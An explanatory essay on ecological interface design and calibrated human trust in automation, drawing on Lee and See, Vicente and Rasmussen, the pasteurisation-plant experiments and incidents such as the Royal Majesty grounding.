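# Ecological interface design and appropriate trust in automation

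## What appropriate trust in automation means and how it is measured

Ecological interface design is a method for designing displays that make the constraints of a work domain visible. A constraint is a physical law, limit or purpose that determines which actions and states are possible or acceptable, such as the boiling point of a coolant or the braking distance of a car. Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente began to describe the method in the late 1980s, for people who control complex systems. These people increasingly share their work with automation. *Trust in automation* (2004), by John Lee and Katrina See, defines automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. Lee and See asked how designers could help people trust automation as much as it deserves and no more. They suggested ecological interface design as one approach to this problem,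 and noted that few researchers had yet tried it.

Two of the failures that Lee and See cite are opposites. In the first, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the ship's GPS antenna cable came apart about 52 minutes after departure. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading alone. The autopilot was not programmed to detect this change, and it stopped correcting for wind and current. The next evening the ship ran aground on a shoal east of Nantucket, about 17 miles from where the officers on watch believed it to be. Nobody was hurt, and the NTSB estimated the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*. Lee and See write that the ship was off course for 24 hours,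 but Ladkin, Sanders and Stuphorn (2003) report a midday departure, which makes it more than 30.

The crew had chances to notice. The bridge carried a Loran-C unit, a radio-navigation receiver independent of GPS. Its data gave the ship's true position but were plotted only after the ship had struck. Professional Mariner, a trade magazine, reports that a lookout called out "blue and white water dead ahead" and that the second officer acknowledged him but did nothing. But trust is only part of the explanation. The NTSB also attributed the accident to weak international standards for training watch officers and for designing and testing integrated bridge systems.

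The other failure occurred in paper mills, where Shoshana Zuboff found in the 1980s that some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the controllers' benefit. One operator she quotes had judged a boiler by its sound, its smell and the colour of the fire, and felt uncomfortable away from these cues.

Lee and See take their names for these failures, misuse and disuse, from earlier work by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. Misuse is relying on automation inappropriately, typically by unknowingly violating an assumption the automation depends on. Disuse is rejecting automation that could have helped. Both terms describe what people do without specifying the role of trust.

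### Trust is an attitude, reliance a behaviour

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot engaged or following an aid's advice. Lee and See object to earlier definitions of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as a state of vulnerability, because these confuse the effect of trust with the effects of other influences on behaviour. They draw on a model by the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour as far as circumstances allow.

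Other factors can intervene along that chain. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and perceived risk also matter. Lee and See single out self-confidence. Operators with little trust in a controller and high self-confidence tend to take manual control, and those with the opposite attitudes tend to leave the controller on. In one study they review, a car navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust in it and use of it more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. In another, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system, although it was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

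A person may ignore an aid without having lost trust in it, or use it all day because they are busy rather than because they trust it.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Appropriate trust is trust that matches what the automation can do. Lee and See judge the match by three properties: calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is how closely trust matches the automation's capability. They call trust that exceeds this capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with differences in capability. Specificity is how much trust is tied to a particular function or moment rather than the whole system.

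An invented example shows how they differ. A driving aid is right 95% of the time in dry weather and 60% of the time in rain, and it rains on half of all days. Two drivers, Anna and Ben, state their trust as the percentage of the time they expect the aid to be right.

| | Aid is right | Anna's trust | Ben's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 95% | 80% | 65% |
| Rain | 60% | 75% | 30% |
| Average | 77.5% | 77.5% | 47.5% |

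Anna's trust matches the aid's capability on average, but her resolution is poor. When capability falls by 35 points in the wet, her trust falls by only five, so she distrusts the aid by 15 points in the dry and overtrusts it by 15 in the wet. Ben has excellent resolution because his trust falls by the full 35 points, but he is badly calibrated because his trust is 30 points too low in both conditions. Anna would look better than Ben on an overall rating, even though she is the one likely to rely on the aid in heavy rain.

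Specificity is how closely trust follows changes in the automation over time and differences between its parts. A third driver's trust might move between 95% and 60% but lag by an hour, so that it is still at 95% an hour into the rain. Her temporal specificity is low. Lee and See compare the effect to a time delay, which makes reliance unstable. Functional specificity concerns the parts. If the aid both warns of obstacles and reads speed-limit signs, and rain impairs only the warnings, a driver with high functional specificity will trust the warnings less but continue to trust the sign readings.

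### Purpose, process and performance

People need information to trust in this discriminating way, and Lee and See sort it into three kinds. Performance is what the automation does and has done, including its reliability. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and the range of uses they intended. For the driving aid, performance information would be its record of hits and misses, process information would include its dependence on a camera that rain obscures, and purpose information might be that its makers intended it for motorways.

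People also use one kind of information to infer another. A driver who knows about the camera can expect trouble in fog even if she has never driven in it, which she could not learn from a record of past performance in rain and sunshine. Trust based on a single kind of information tends to be volatile, and trust declines when the kinds conflict, such as when the automation does not perform as its stated purpose implies. Lee and See add that a display must not only supply the information but also suit the reasoning, analogy and feeling through which people come to trust.

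### The pasteurisation-plant experiments

Much of the early evidence comes from experiments by Bonnie Muir, Neville Moray and John Lee using a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the experiment that Lee and Moray published in 1992. Participants ran two pumps and a heater and could set each to automatic or manual control. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

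Lee and Moray fitted a time-series model to the ratings, in which trust depends on trust after the previous trial, on the plant's output and on whether a pump fault occurred. In a simplified form:

*T*(*t*) = *a* · *T*(*t* − 1) + *b* · *P*(*t*) − *c* · *F*(*t*)

Here *T* is trust, *P* is output, and *F* is 1 on a trial with a fault and 0 otherwise. The coefficient *a*, between 0 and 1, determines how much trust carries over from one trial to the next. If *a* were 0.7 and a fault lowered trust by three points (invented numbers), trust would still be 2.1 points down one trial later and about one point down after three, other things being equal. Trust therefore still reflects the broken pump for several trials after a repair, which makes its slow return a matter of temporal specificity.

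When a fault persists, trust keeps falling until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. A fault's predictability matters as much as its size, and a small fault with erratic effects damaged trust more than a large constant error did. This is reasonable, since an operator can compensate for a pump that always delivers too little. For trust to recover, the operator must also use the automatic controller again. An operator who has taken over a pump by hand cannot see how the automatic controller would have performed, which Lee and See suggest is one reason trust did not recover fully when reliability improved.

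Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments on the plant. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. Lee also found that operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. Muir and Moray, in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), found the same inverse relation between trust and monitoring. People who trust a controller more therefore give themselves fewer chances to discover that their trust is misplaced.

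The results on functional specificity are fairly encouraging. Distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to another function of that component, but not to an independent component in the same plant. Operators' trust was thus specific to components, though not to functions within them. Muir and Moray also found that any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even one that had no effect on the performance of the whole system. Whether that counts as miscalibration depends on whether the trust concerns the component, which had erred, or the whole system, whose performance was unaffected.

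Muir and Moray found that operators' trust rested first on faith, then on dependability and only later on predictability. In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt the plant and repeated the tasks with 12 male students and later with engineering students. Lee found instead that dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout. Faults had relatively small effects on trust in these replications, and lost trust recovered when the plant ran without faults. The size of the drop after a fault may therefore depend partly on the plant and its operators.

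Yang and colleagues tested the asymmetry between success and failure on a different task. Seventy-five participants tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier. On each of 40 trials they gave a first answer, received advice from an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, gave a final answer, and rated their trust in the aid. Failures again moved trust more than successes did. The same kind of error by the aid lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was also wrong, and correct advice raised trust more when the participant's first answer had been wrong. Participants were rating the aid partly by how things turned out for them, and changing the aid's accuracy would not remove this source of miscalibration.

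### Questionnaires, behaviour and the missing yardstick

Researchers measure trust either by asking people about it or by watching what they do. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 papers on attempts to calibrate trust, selected from over a thousand. None of the studies took place in the field. Sixteen used a questionnaire by Jian and colleagues. In others, researchers asked a single question they had written themselves, which interrupts the task less but is less reliable. Many questionnaires contain separate items for performance, process and purpose, yet few researchers analyse the answers separately. The questionnaires also do not all measure the same thing. The trust and distrust items in Jian's questionnaire behave as distinct attitudes rather than opposites, and its scores agree only weakly with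 those from a scale built around performance, process and purpose.

Behavioural measures include how often people follow advice, how many errors they make and how quickly they respond. Some researchers prefer these measures because they consider them more objective. They are objective measures of reliance, which can change even when trust does not, as explained above.

Either kind of measure can show calibration only when researchers compare it with what the automation can do. Wischnewski and colleagues found that researchers most often give people a more reliable or a less reliable system and check whether the more reliable one gets higher trust ratings. Anna would pass this test, with her 80% against 75%. Passing shows that people can tell the systems apart, but not whether they overtrust both. Other researchers correlate trust with capability, or measure how much trust changes when reliability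 changes. This comes closer to measuring resolution, but a person whose trust swings widely can score well on sensitivity and still rely on the automation at the wrong times.

A stricter method is to work out the ideal behaviour in advance and count departures from it, as 18 of the papers did in some form. Jensen and colleagues had people look for dangerous vehicles in a set of images, either checking each image themselves or delegating it to an automated aid. Because participants earned credit for speed and accuracy, the experimenters could calculate how many images they ought to delegate at each level of the aid's reliability. Delegating 18 would count as overtrust, for example, and delegating 10 as undertrust. This gives an absolute standard, but it treats delegation as trust when participants may only want less work.

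A higher trust score does not by itself meet any of these standards. Wischnewski and colleagues excluded studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation, because nobody can judge whether an increase in trust is appropriate without knowing the system's ability. Only two medical papers met their criteria, since many others in that field had tried to raise trust regardless of what the system could do. A good reputation or a human-like appearance can also raise trust without making a system more reliable. Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". Suppose a new display raised Anna's trust by ten points in all weathers, to 90% in the dry and 85% in the rain. A questionnaire would show a clear gain, but her average error would still be 15 points, and her error in the rain would have grown from 15 to 25.

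## How ecological interface design works

Ecological interface design began as a response to industrial accidents. In the 1960s, researchers at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark studied the reliability of nuclear plants and concluded that they could not assess the equipment separately from its operators. Jens Rasmussen reviewed 29 serious cases from the nuclear industry and 100 accidents in air transport. The errors behind them arose when people faced unfamiliar situations that designers had not anticipated or could not have anticipated. In normal conditions, trained and experienced operators could often make up for a poor display.

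Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) built a theory of design on this finding in *Ecological Interface Design*. They sort events into three classes. Familiar events happen often, and operators have the skills to handle them. Unfamiliar but anticipated events are rare, but designers have prepared for them with procedures, decision aids or automatic controllers. Nobody has prepared for unanticipated events, so operators must improvise. Errors in routine work are typically slips, in which a person intends the right action but carries it out wrongly. Errors in unanticipated events are more often mistakes, in which the intention itself is wrong. Clear labels and a sensible layout reduce slips but do little to prevent mistakes.

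Control-room designers commonly chose a set of possible events and worked out what information an operator would need to diagnose each one. This procedure cannot cover events outside that set, such as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Edward Frederick, one of the operators, later told Congress that the instruments suited the emergencies the designers had anticipated but could lead operators to wrong conclusions in others.

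Vicente and Rasmussen start from the relations that hold among a plant's variables when it is working. These relations, or constraints, come from physical laws and from how engineers built the plant. A fault changes the plant and so breaks one or more constraints, which means an operator who can see a broken constraint can detect a fault that nobody imagined beforehand. To tell whether a constraint has broken, she needs to see every variable in it. Since nobody knows in advance which constraint a fault will break, the display has to include all the constraints that bear on the plant's goals.

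A designer must then identify the constraints and present them in a form people can use. Vicente and Rasmussen use the abstraction hierarchy to identify the constraints, and Rasmussen's account of skills, rules and knowledge to decide how to present them.

### Skills, rules and knowledge

Rasmussen distinguished three levels at which people control their own behaviour. Suppose an operator runs a plant that heats and stores water. At the level of skill, she fills a tank to its mark by adjusting a valve as she watches the water rise, with little thought. At the level of rules, she recognises a cue and does what has worked before. For example, when the water drops below a red line, she opens the inlet valve. She works at the level of knowledge when no rule fits, such as when the inlet valve is fully open but the water is still falling. She then has to use her understanding of the plant to work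 out where the water could be going, and try out possible actions in her head before she takes one.

A plant operator can use the same water-level gauge in three ways. In Rasmussen's terms, the level is a signal when it guides her hand, a sign when it triggers a rule, and a symbol when it stands for a property of the plant she can reason about.

Skills and rules are fast and take little effort, but they work only in situations a person has learned to recognise. Reasoning can deal with new situations, but it is slower, takes more effort and is more prone to error. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who had people judge size either by eye or by arithmetic. More of them got the exact answer by arithmetic, but the spread of their answers was more than ten times as wide as for judgements by eye, which were rarely exact but always close. Vicente and Rasmussen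 argue that plant operators are well placed to use perception because they work with one interface for years, though they do not claim that perception is better in general.

People also rely on what a display shows even when it gives them no good reason to. Erik Hollnagel found that control engineers often treated a process as if it were physically laid out as the display showed it. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people diagrams of the ways a system could fail, with some categories of failure missing. Both technical experts and novices tended to ignore the missing categories, even when the researchers told them to consider failures outside the diagram. In a later study of management decisions, people with a deliberately incomplete diagram did worse than people with no diagram. A display that leaves out part of a plant can therefore do harm, because operators tend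 to treat the display as complete.

### The abstraction hierarchy

An abstraction hierarchy describes one system at several levels, from its purposes down to its physical parts. The number of levels depends on the domain, and five have proved useful for process plants. Vicente and Rasmussen tried the method on DURESS (Dual Reservoir System Simulation), a computer simulation of a plant that heats and stores water. As an illustration, the right-hand column below applies their five definitions to a plant of this kind.

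| Level | What it describes | In a plant like DURESS |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Why the system exists | Deliver enough water from each reservoir at the required temperature |
| Abstract function | Flows of mass, energy, information or value | Balances of water and heat for each reservoir |
| Generalised function | The basic functions of the plant | Pumping, heating, storing and releasing water |
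| Physical function | The components, their characteristics and connections | Settings and capacities of pumps, valves and heaters |
| Physical form | What the components look like and where they are | The position of a valve, the size of a tank |

Each row describes the whole plant in its own terms. The rows above it show why something is there, and the rows below show how the plant does it. For example, the heater is there to heat water, heating maintains the right heat balance, and that balance keeps the delivered water at the right temperature.

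These links between means and ends narrow the search for a fault. Suppose one reservoir delivers enough water, but the water is too cool. The operator sees at the top level which purpose has failed. One level down, she sees that the water balance is in order but too little heat is going in, so she can check that reservoir's heater and ignore the pumps and valves. A parts list would also divide the plant into smaller pieces, but it would not show her which parts serve the failed purpose.

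There is some evidence that people solve problems like this. Researchers recorded chess masters, programmers, electronics repairers and nuclear operators at work, and could map what they said onto such a hierarchy. In nearly all of these studies, people began with general functions and then moved to details. Other studies describe experts' knowledge as a "functional hierarchy" without defining the term precisely. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge that equating this with the abstraction hierarchy would go well beyond the data.

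### The three design principles

The method aims for a display that supports people at all three levels without forcing them to reason harder than the task demands. A display that supported only skills and rules would fail, because how hard people have to think also depends on the task and their experience. A beginner may have to work out something that an expert sees at a glance. Vicente and Rasmussen state one principle for each level.

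To support skills, a display should let the operator control the plant by handling the objects she sees on the screen. She would drag the image of a valve with a mouse or trackball rather than type a command. The display should also build larger visual patterns out of smaller ones, to match the way her small movements combine into larger ones as she gains skill. A practised musician, for example, reads a cluster of notes as one shape and plays it as one movement. Such a display lets a novice attend to a single valve and an expert to a whole stream of water.

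For rules, the constraints of the work domain should consistently match the cues on the display one to one. Operators at Three Mile Island had no such match. They had learned to judge how much coolant the reactor held from the water level in one vessel, the pressuriser, which worked while the reactor was in its usual state. During the accident the coolant reached its boiling point and pockets of steam formed, so the pressuriser level no longer indicated the amount of coolant. The operators kept using it and concluded that there was plenty of water. Vicente and Rasmussen call this kind of situation a procedural trap, and argue that the display should have shown directly that the coolant had reached boiling conditions. They point to Leo Beltracchi's display, which plots the state of a nuclear plant on a diagram of temperature and entropy so that an operator can see how close the water is to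 boiling.

If the cues represent the plant's constraints, an operator who follows them can get much of the benefit of reasoning from the physics with only the effort of following a rule.

The principle for knowledge-based behavior is to display the work domain as an abstraction hierarchy. The display then serves as a mental model outside the operator's head. She can use it to think through the consequences of an action without having to remember a network of causes and effects at the same time.

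### DURESS and the balance of water

Vicente and Rasmussen compared two interfaces for DURESS. The first showed only the component settings and the variables that operators had to keep on target. The second also showed higher-level variables, such as flows and balances. An operator using the first interface could have worked out some of the balances, but only through knowledge-based reasoning.

The water balance of one reservoir is simple:

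change in volume per second = inflow − outflow

If 10 units of water flow into a tank each second and 8 flow out, the volume should rise by 2 units a second. A graphic can show this without numbers. The inflow appears as a horizontal bar above the tank and the outflow as a bar below it. Both bars start from the same left-hand edge, and a line joins their right-hand ends. If the flows are equal, the line is vertical. With an inflow of 10 and an outflow of 8, the top bar is longer and the line leans. The lean is an emergent feature, a visual property that arises from the two bars together. It shows the operator which way the volume should be moving and how fast, and she can compare it with the water level drawn beside it.

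Suppose the line leans but the level stays still. Two units of water a second are unaccounted for. The operator can see that something is wrong even if she has never met the fault before and the designer never thought of it, but she cannot yet see the cause. The tank may be leaking, the inflow meter may read too high, the outflow meter may read too low, or the level gauge may be stuck.

The heat balance can narrow down the possible causes. Suppose water enters at 10°C, the tank stays at 40°C, and one unit of heat warms one unit of water by one degree. Ignoring heat lost through the walls, an inflow of 10 units a second needs 300 units of heat a second, and an inflow of 8 needs 240. If the temperature is steady and the heater is supplying 240 units, only 8 units of water are coming in each second and the inflow meter is wrong. If the heater is supplying 300, the inflow meter is right and the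 other three possible causes remain. The method calls for the whole set of constraints because one broken balance reveals a fault, but locating the fault often requires checking another balance.

Engineers can also program a computer to make this comparison, and control theorists had already done so for automatic fault detection. Vicente and Rasmussen instead give the operator the information and leave her to detect, diagnose and correct faults.

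Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledged that their approach has limits. Designers can show only the constraints they know about. Some higher-level variables have no sensor, although they can sometimes be calculated from others. Measurements are also noisy, so the balances never match exactly, even in a healthy plant. If each flow meter in the example could be off by one unit, a gap of two units might be only measurement error. In 1992 Vicente and Rasmussen left open how well people would cope with such uncertainty.

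### What "ecological" means

*Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) traces the word "ecological" to the psychologist James Gibson, who studied how animals and people perceive the surroundings in which they act. The word does not refer to conservation here. Gibson argued that perception offers much richer guidance for action than psychologists had supposed. As a person moves, the scene flows past the eye in patterns that depend in regular ways on speed, direction and distance. He held that the person can steer by these patterns without first calculating where everything is, and called this direct perception. He called the possibilities for action that the surroundings offer "affordances".

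In Gibson's account of driving, a driver sees a "field of safe travel", the area of road ahead that the car can enter without hitting anything. The field bends around parked cars and shrinks when a pedestrian steps out. To stay safe, the driver must keep the car's minimum stopping distance within this field. Both the field and the stopping distance are constraints, and a competent driver sees how they relate without having to calculate it.

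The operator of a nuclear plant cannot see mass and energy and knows about them only through instruments. According to van Paassen and colleagues, traditional control rooms typically contained all the necessary data but did not organise them so that the important relations stood out. Ecological interface design tries to give the operator a visual pattern that shows her the state of the plant, much as the view through the windscreen shows a driver the road. The leaning line in the DURESS example is such a pattern. The artificial horizon, which gives a pilot in cloud a substitute for the horizon she cannot see, is an older example that was in use long before anyone formulated the method.

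The comparison with natural vision is imperfect because light reaches the driver's eye from the road itself, whereas everything the operator sees depends on sensors and on the designer's model of the plant. A misleading graphic can look as direct and convincing as an accurate one.

### How designers have used the method

The 1992 paper left open whether the method would work outside process control. *Ecological interface design two decades on* (McIlroy and Stanton, 2015) reviewed how designers had applied it since then and found that 40% of applications did not cite the skills, rules and knowledge framework, although two of the three principles make little sense without it. *Encouraging Eco-Driving* (McIlroy, 2016), a doctoral thesis, lists 75 applications in aviation, medicine, power generation, road vehicles and other fields. The list includes only work that named the method and presented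 a design. In all but three applications, the designers at least mentioned analysing the work domain, the step that produces the abstraction hierarchy.

Most designers thus used the part of the method that determines what to show, but many did not report using the part that determines how to show it. The 40% is a count of citations, so it is only a rough guide to practice. Some designers may have considered skills and rules without saying so, and others cited the idea but did not design with it. The developers of one cockpit display, for instance, introduced the idea only after describing their design, to justify it. McIlroy, by contrast, used skills, rules and knowledge, but not the rest of the method, to develop an accelerator pedal that vibrates to encourage efficient driving. He wrote that the result could not be called an ecological interface.

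The gap matters when experimenters compare an "ecological" display with a conventional one. If the ecological display does badly, its designers may have left out a relevant constraint or included it in a form that people had to puzzle over. McIlroy and Stanton ask designers to report clearly which parts of the method they used and what they changed.

In *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek (2014) addressed concerns and misconceptions about the method, some of which came from their own projects. They wanted designers to focus on the general lessons rather than the label, and expected the word "ecological" to become redundant as designers concentrated on supporting "productive thinking". One misconception is that the method prescribes a style of display. In the 2018 post *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?*, one of the method's developers says this common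 question is impossible to answer because the method is a process for exploring a work domain to find useful representations. The post gives four interfaces with different forms as examples.

This reply is consistent with the 1992 principles, which do not mention bars, slopes or any other shape. But it makes the method harder to test, since its defenders can always blame a failed display on the designer's exploration of the domain. Each experiment can show only whether a particular display helped people with a particular task, so support for the method has to come from many experiments, and so far these are concentrated in certain kinds of work. Bennett and Flach (2019), in *Ecological Interface Design*, found large improvements in performance where physical laws govern the work, as in process control. They also found that researchers had largely ignored work governed by people's intentions,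 such as searching for information, and had seldom studied displays for senses other than sight. Their assessment is a sympathetic one, since both had helped to develop the approach.

### The plant and the automation that controls it

In the original method, the abstraction hierarchy represents the controlled system. McIlroy notes that the analysis is independent of any particular workers, tasks or automation. If an automatic controller operates the inlet valve in DURESS, the water balance and the graphic are the same as if a person had moved the valve. If the level drifts away from its target, the operator can see that the controller is not keeping it there. In Lee and See's terms, she has information about the controller's performance. But she cannot see which sensor it relies on or what level it is set to maintain, so she has little information about its process or purpose.

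The grounding of the Royal Majesty shows the possible benefits and limits of displaying only the controlled system. Two correct measurements of a ship's position must agree, a constraint that holds whatever the autopilot is doing. A display that plotted the GPS and Loran-C positions together would have shown them drifting apart, and the officers could have seen that one of them was wrong. They would also have needed a display of the automation to learn that the GPS receiver had switched to dead reckoning and that the autopilot could not detect the change.

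Vicente and Rasmussen suggested that designers might later add constraints beyond those of the plant, such as operators' tasks and strategies, the boundaries of safe operation, and regulations, but they did not list automation as an example. Cognitive work analysis, a broader set of techniques that grew from the same research, includes a stage for deciding which people or machines can do which work, but the original version of ecological interface design did not use it.

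Designers who take automation into account may decide to show less of the system. van Paassen and colleagues describe an approach to uncrewed vehicles in which, as automation takes on more of the work, the functions it controls become less relevant to the operator's display. Showing less suits an operator who is planning a mission and wants to leave the steering to the vehicle, but an operator who has to judge whether the vehicle is steering properly would lose some of the evidence she needs.

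## The proposal that displays should suit the ways people form trust

An operator who watches a plant's water balance can see whether the automatic controller is working now, but not when it is likely to fail. Lee and See argued in 2004 that operators also need information about the controller itself, in a form that suits the ways people develop trust.

Lee and See note that people can rarely observe automation directly, so most of what they know about it comes from a display. To trust it appropriately, they need information about its purpose, process and performance. The information must be detailed enough to distinguish one function or mode from another, or people can only trust or distrust the system as a whole. But Lee and See add that supplying this information will not ensure appropriate trust, because reasoning about evidence (the analytic process) is only one way people form trust.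 They also judge automation by the category it seems to belong to (the analogical process) and respond to it emotionally (the affective process). A display should therefore organise the information so that people can absorb it in all three ways. Lee and See describe their design guidance as tentative.

### Reasoning, category and feeling

Suppose an automatic controller keeps a water tank full by opening and closing the inlet valve. It relies on a gauge that reads too high when there is foam on the water, so foam causes the controller to close the valve too early and the tank runs low.

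An operator who reasons analytically works from what she knows about the gauge. She might estimate that the controller fails on 5% of shifts when the water is clear and on 25% when there is foam. If she loses 20 minutes to each failure and running the valve by hand takes two minutes a shift, she should leave the controller on in clear water, where she can expect to lose one minute a shift to failures, and take over in foam, where she can expect to lose five. Her trust depends on her estimates of failure, and her decision to rely on the controller depends on how the expected loss compares with the time manual work takes. Lee and See regard such calculations as a useful standard for how much trust is justified, but they doubt that trust develops this way, since even experts seldom calculate consciously or compare every option.

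Analogical judgement takes less effort. The operator may trust the controller because the same model worked well at her last plant, a colleague recommends it, or company rules require her to leave it on. Hearsay alone can change how people respond to automation. People tend to respond more slowly to warnings from a system that gives false alarms, but in an experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect. Lee and See warn that trust based on a category can collapse in abnormal situations, when the assurances behind it no longer hold. For example, a controller's good record at a plant without foam is a poor guide to how it will behave in foam.

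The affective process concerns what the operator feels. If the tank once ran low on her shift, she may feel uneasy whenever the controller is on, before she has thought about why. Lee and See support this part of their account with research by Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues on people with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex, who could still reason but had impaired emotions. In a gambling task, these patients pursued immediate prospects, ignored long-term consequences and did much worse than healthy participants. The healthy participants began to sweat slightly when about to make risky choices, and began to avoid those choices, before they explicitly recognised the risk.

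These experiments involved gambling, not automation. James Rilling and colleagues studied something closer to automation by having people play a repeated cooperation game with human and computer partners. One brain region became active after either kind of partner cooperated, but another became active only after a human partner did. Emotional responses to people may therefore carry over only partly to machines.

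Lee and See also claim that feeling influences reasoning more than reasoning influences feeling. In their model, trust is ultimately an affective response, and it affects which information people select and how they interpret it. An uneasy operator may see a small dip in the water level as the start of a failure, while a relaxed one dismisses it as noise. Both can then reason correctly and still reach different conclusions. Learning about the foam might reassure the uneasy operator that the controller is safe in clear water, but if Lee and See are right, the explanation would affect her unease less than her unease affects her reasoning. They cite a 2001 article by George Loewenstein and colleagues on emotion and risk to support this claim. The same plausibly holds for automation, but research on risk in general cannot show how large the difference is for an operator who has used one controller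 for years.

### The comparison with skills, rules and knowledge

Lee and See match two of their three processes to Rasmussen's levels of behaviour.

| Process by which trust forms | Matching level of behaviour | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic | Knowledge | Reasoning from a model of how the system works |
| Analogical | Rules | A familiar cue or category leads straight to a response |
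| Affective | None | |

They consider analogical trust a very close match for rule-based behaviour, and the two also fail in similar ways. The operators at Three Mile Island followed a cue that had worked in the reactor's usual state but misled them when that state changed. Someone who trusts a controller because of its category can be misled in the same way.

This leaves skills and feelings unpaired. They do different jobs, although both work quickly and with little conscious thought. Skill guides an operator's hand as she watches the water rise, whereas feeling is a judgement that something is good or bad, so she can fill a tank smoothly with a pump she dislikes.

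Feeling and skill also matter at different moments. In Rasmussen's account, a person whose rules do not fit the situation has to reason. Lee and See hold that emotion can guide behaviour when rules fail and the person has no capacity left for reasoning. An ecological display should help most in this situation, because it lets the operator reason about an unfamiliar event with less effort. If so, the display might make her depend less on feeling without any feature that appeals to feeling.

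Rasmussen's levels also differ in how much effort they take, which gives designers a reason to let people use the easier ones where possible. Applying the same preference to trust would be risky, because a quick feeling of confidence saves effort but helps the operator only if the controller is trustworthy.

Lee and See listed the link between the two sets of three as a question for research, along with how purpose, process and performance relate to the abstraction hierarchy. Both schemes run from why something exists to what it does, but the hierarchy describes the plant, while purpose, process and performance describe the automation. In the example, the plant exists to deliver water and the controller exists to keep the tank full. The operator needs to know how foam in the plant affects the controller, but neither description alone would show this.

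One could view an ecological display as showing the context in which the automation works. But Lee and See knew of no research on how to relate a display of this context to a display of the automation's capabilities. They knew of few attempts to combine ecological displays with displays of automation, and cited Hiroshi Furukawa and Toshiyuki Inagaki as an exception.

### Pictures, photographs and voices

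Vicente and Rasmussen's principle for rule-based behavior is that cues on a display should correspond one to one with the constraints of the work. Applied to trust, it would require anything on a display that raises or lowers trust to correspond to what the automation can do. Much of the evidence Lee and See cite concerns features that don't meet this requirement.

In an online survey of over 1,400 people, B. J. Fogg and colleagues found that websites seemed more credible if they responded quickly, listed a physical address and included photographs of the organisation. A research article seemed more trustworthy with a formal photograph of its author and less trustworthy with an informal one. In other studies, cool colours and a balanced layout increased trust.

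The results for automation are similar. Michelle Yeh and Christopher Wickens found that people trusted and relied more on an aid that pointed out targets when the images were more realistic. Pilots were more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. People also trusted a system more when it used only synthetic speech than when it mixed synthetic and human speech. More urgent warnings made people comply more often, even when many of the warnings were false alarms.

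Some of these features may be weak evidence of trustworthiness. For example, a company that lists its address is easier to hold to account. But once designers know which features raise trust, they can add them to a bad system as easily as to a good one.

Lee and See tentatively suggest that vivid images and specific instances affect trust by producing stronger feelings than abstract data do. The photographs could also work by analogy, since a formal portrait may lead people to class the author with serious professionals, so an increase in trust isn't enough to tell which process produced it.

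These findings show a gap in the last step of the argument. There is good reason to consider format, because a display that ignores how people form trust may fail to convey accurate information. But a display that suits all three processes may still not produce appropriate trust, because the same format would also make inaccurate information more convincing, including a false reading from the foam-covered gauge.

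Lee and See recognise the danger, and their first piece of advice is to design for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. They warn that a computer voice designed to act as a conversational partner can create false expectations. They also caution against photographs, but because these can lower trust by making a system harder to use and by striking some people as manipulative. Yet they also write that designers who want to "maximize trust" should choose a computer voice whose personality matches the user's. That would serve the goal of greater trust, which they tell designers to avoid, unless the voice's personality somehow corresponded to the system's ability.

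Liao and Sundar (2022) raise the same concern about AI in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*. They call for separating how trustworthy a model is from how an interface communicates this. They warn that malicious designers can manipulate cues to win undeserved trust, and that well-intentioned designers can also produce bad ones.

A format can help if it changes with the automation's capability. Lee and See cite an experiment by Montgomery and Sorkin, who varied the brightness of information sources according to their reliability. Participants gave the reliable sources more weight. If the system can detect foam, the tank's designers could similarly make the controller's symbol fade as foam builds up, so the operator could see at a glance that she should trust it less. As Lee and See describe it, the experiment measured how much weight people gave each source rather than how much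 they trusted it, so it is better evidence about reliance than about trust.

A display format that does not change with the automation's capability can still look successful in an experiment. Anna and Ben's driving aid is right 95% of the time in dry weather and 60% in rain. Suppose a more attractive display with no new information raises their trust by 15 points in all weather.

| | Anna, dry | Anna, rain | Anna's average error | Ben, dry | Ben, rain | Ben's average error |
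|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 75% | 15 points | 65% | 30% | 30 points |
| After | 95% | 90% | 15 points | 80% | 45% | 15 points |

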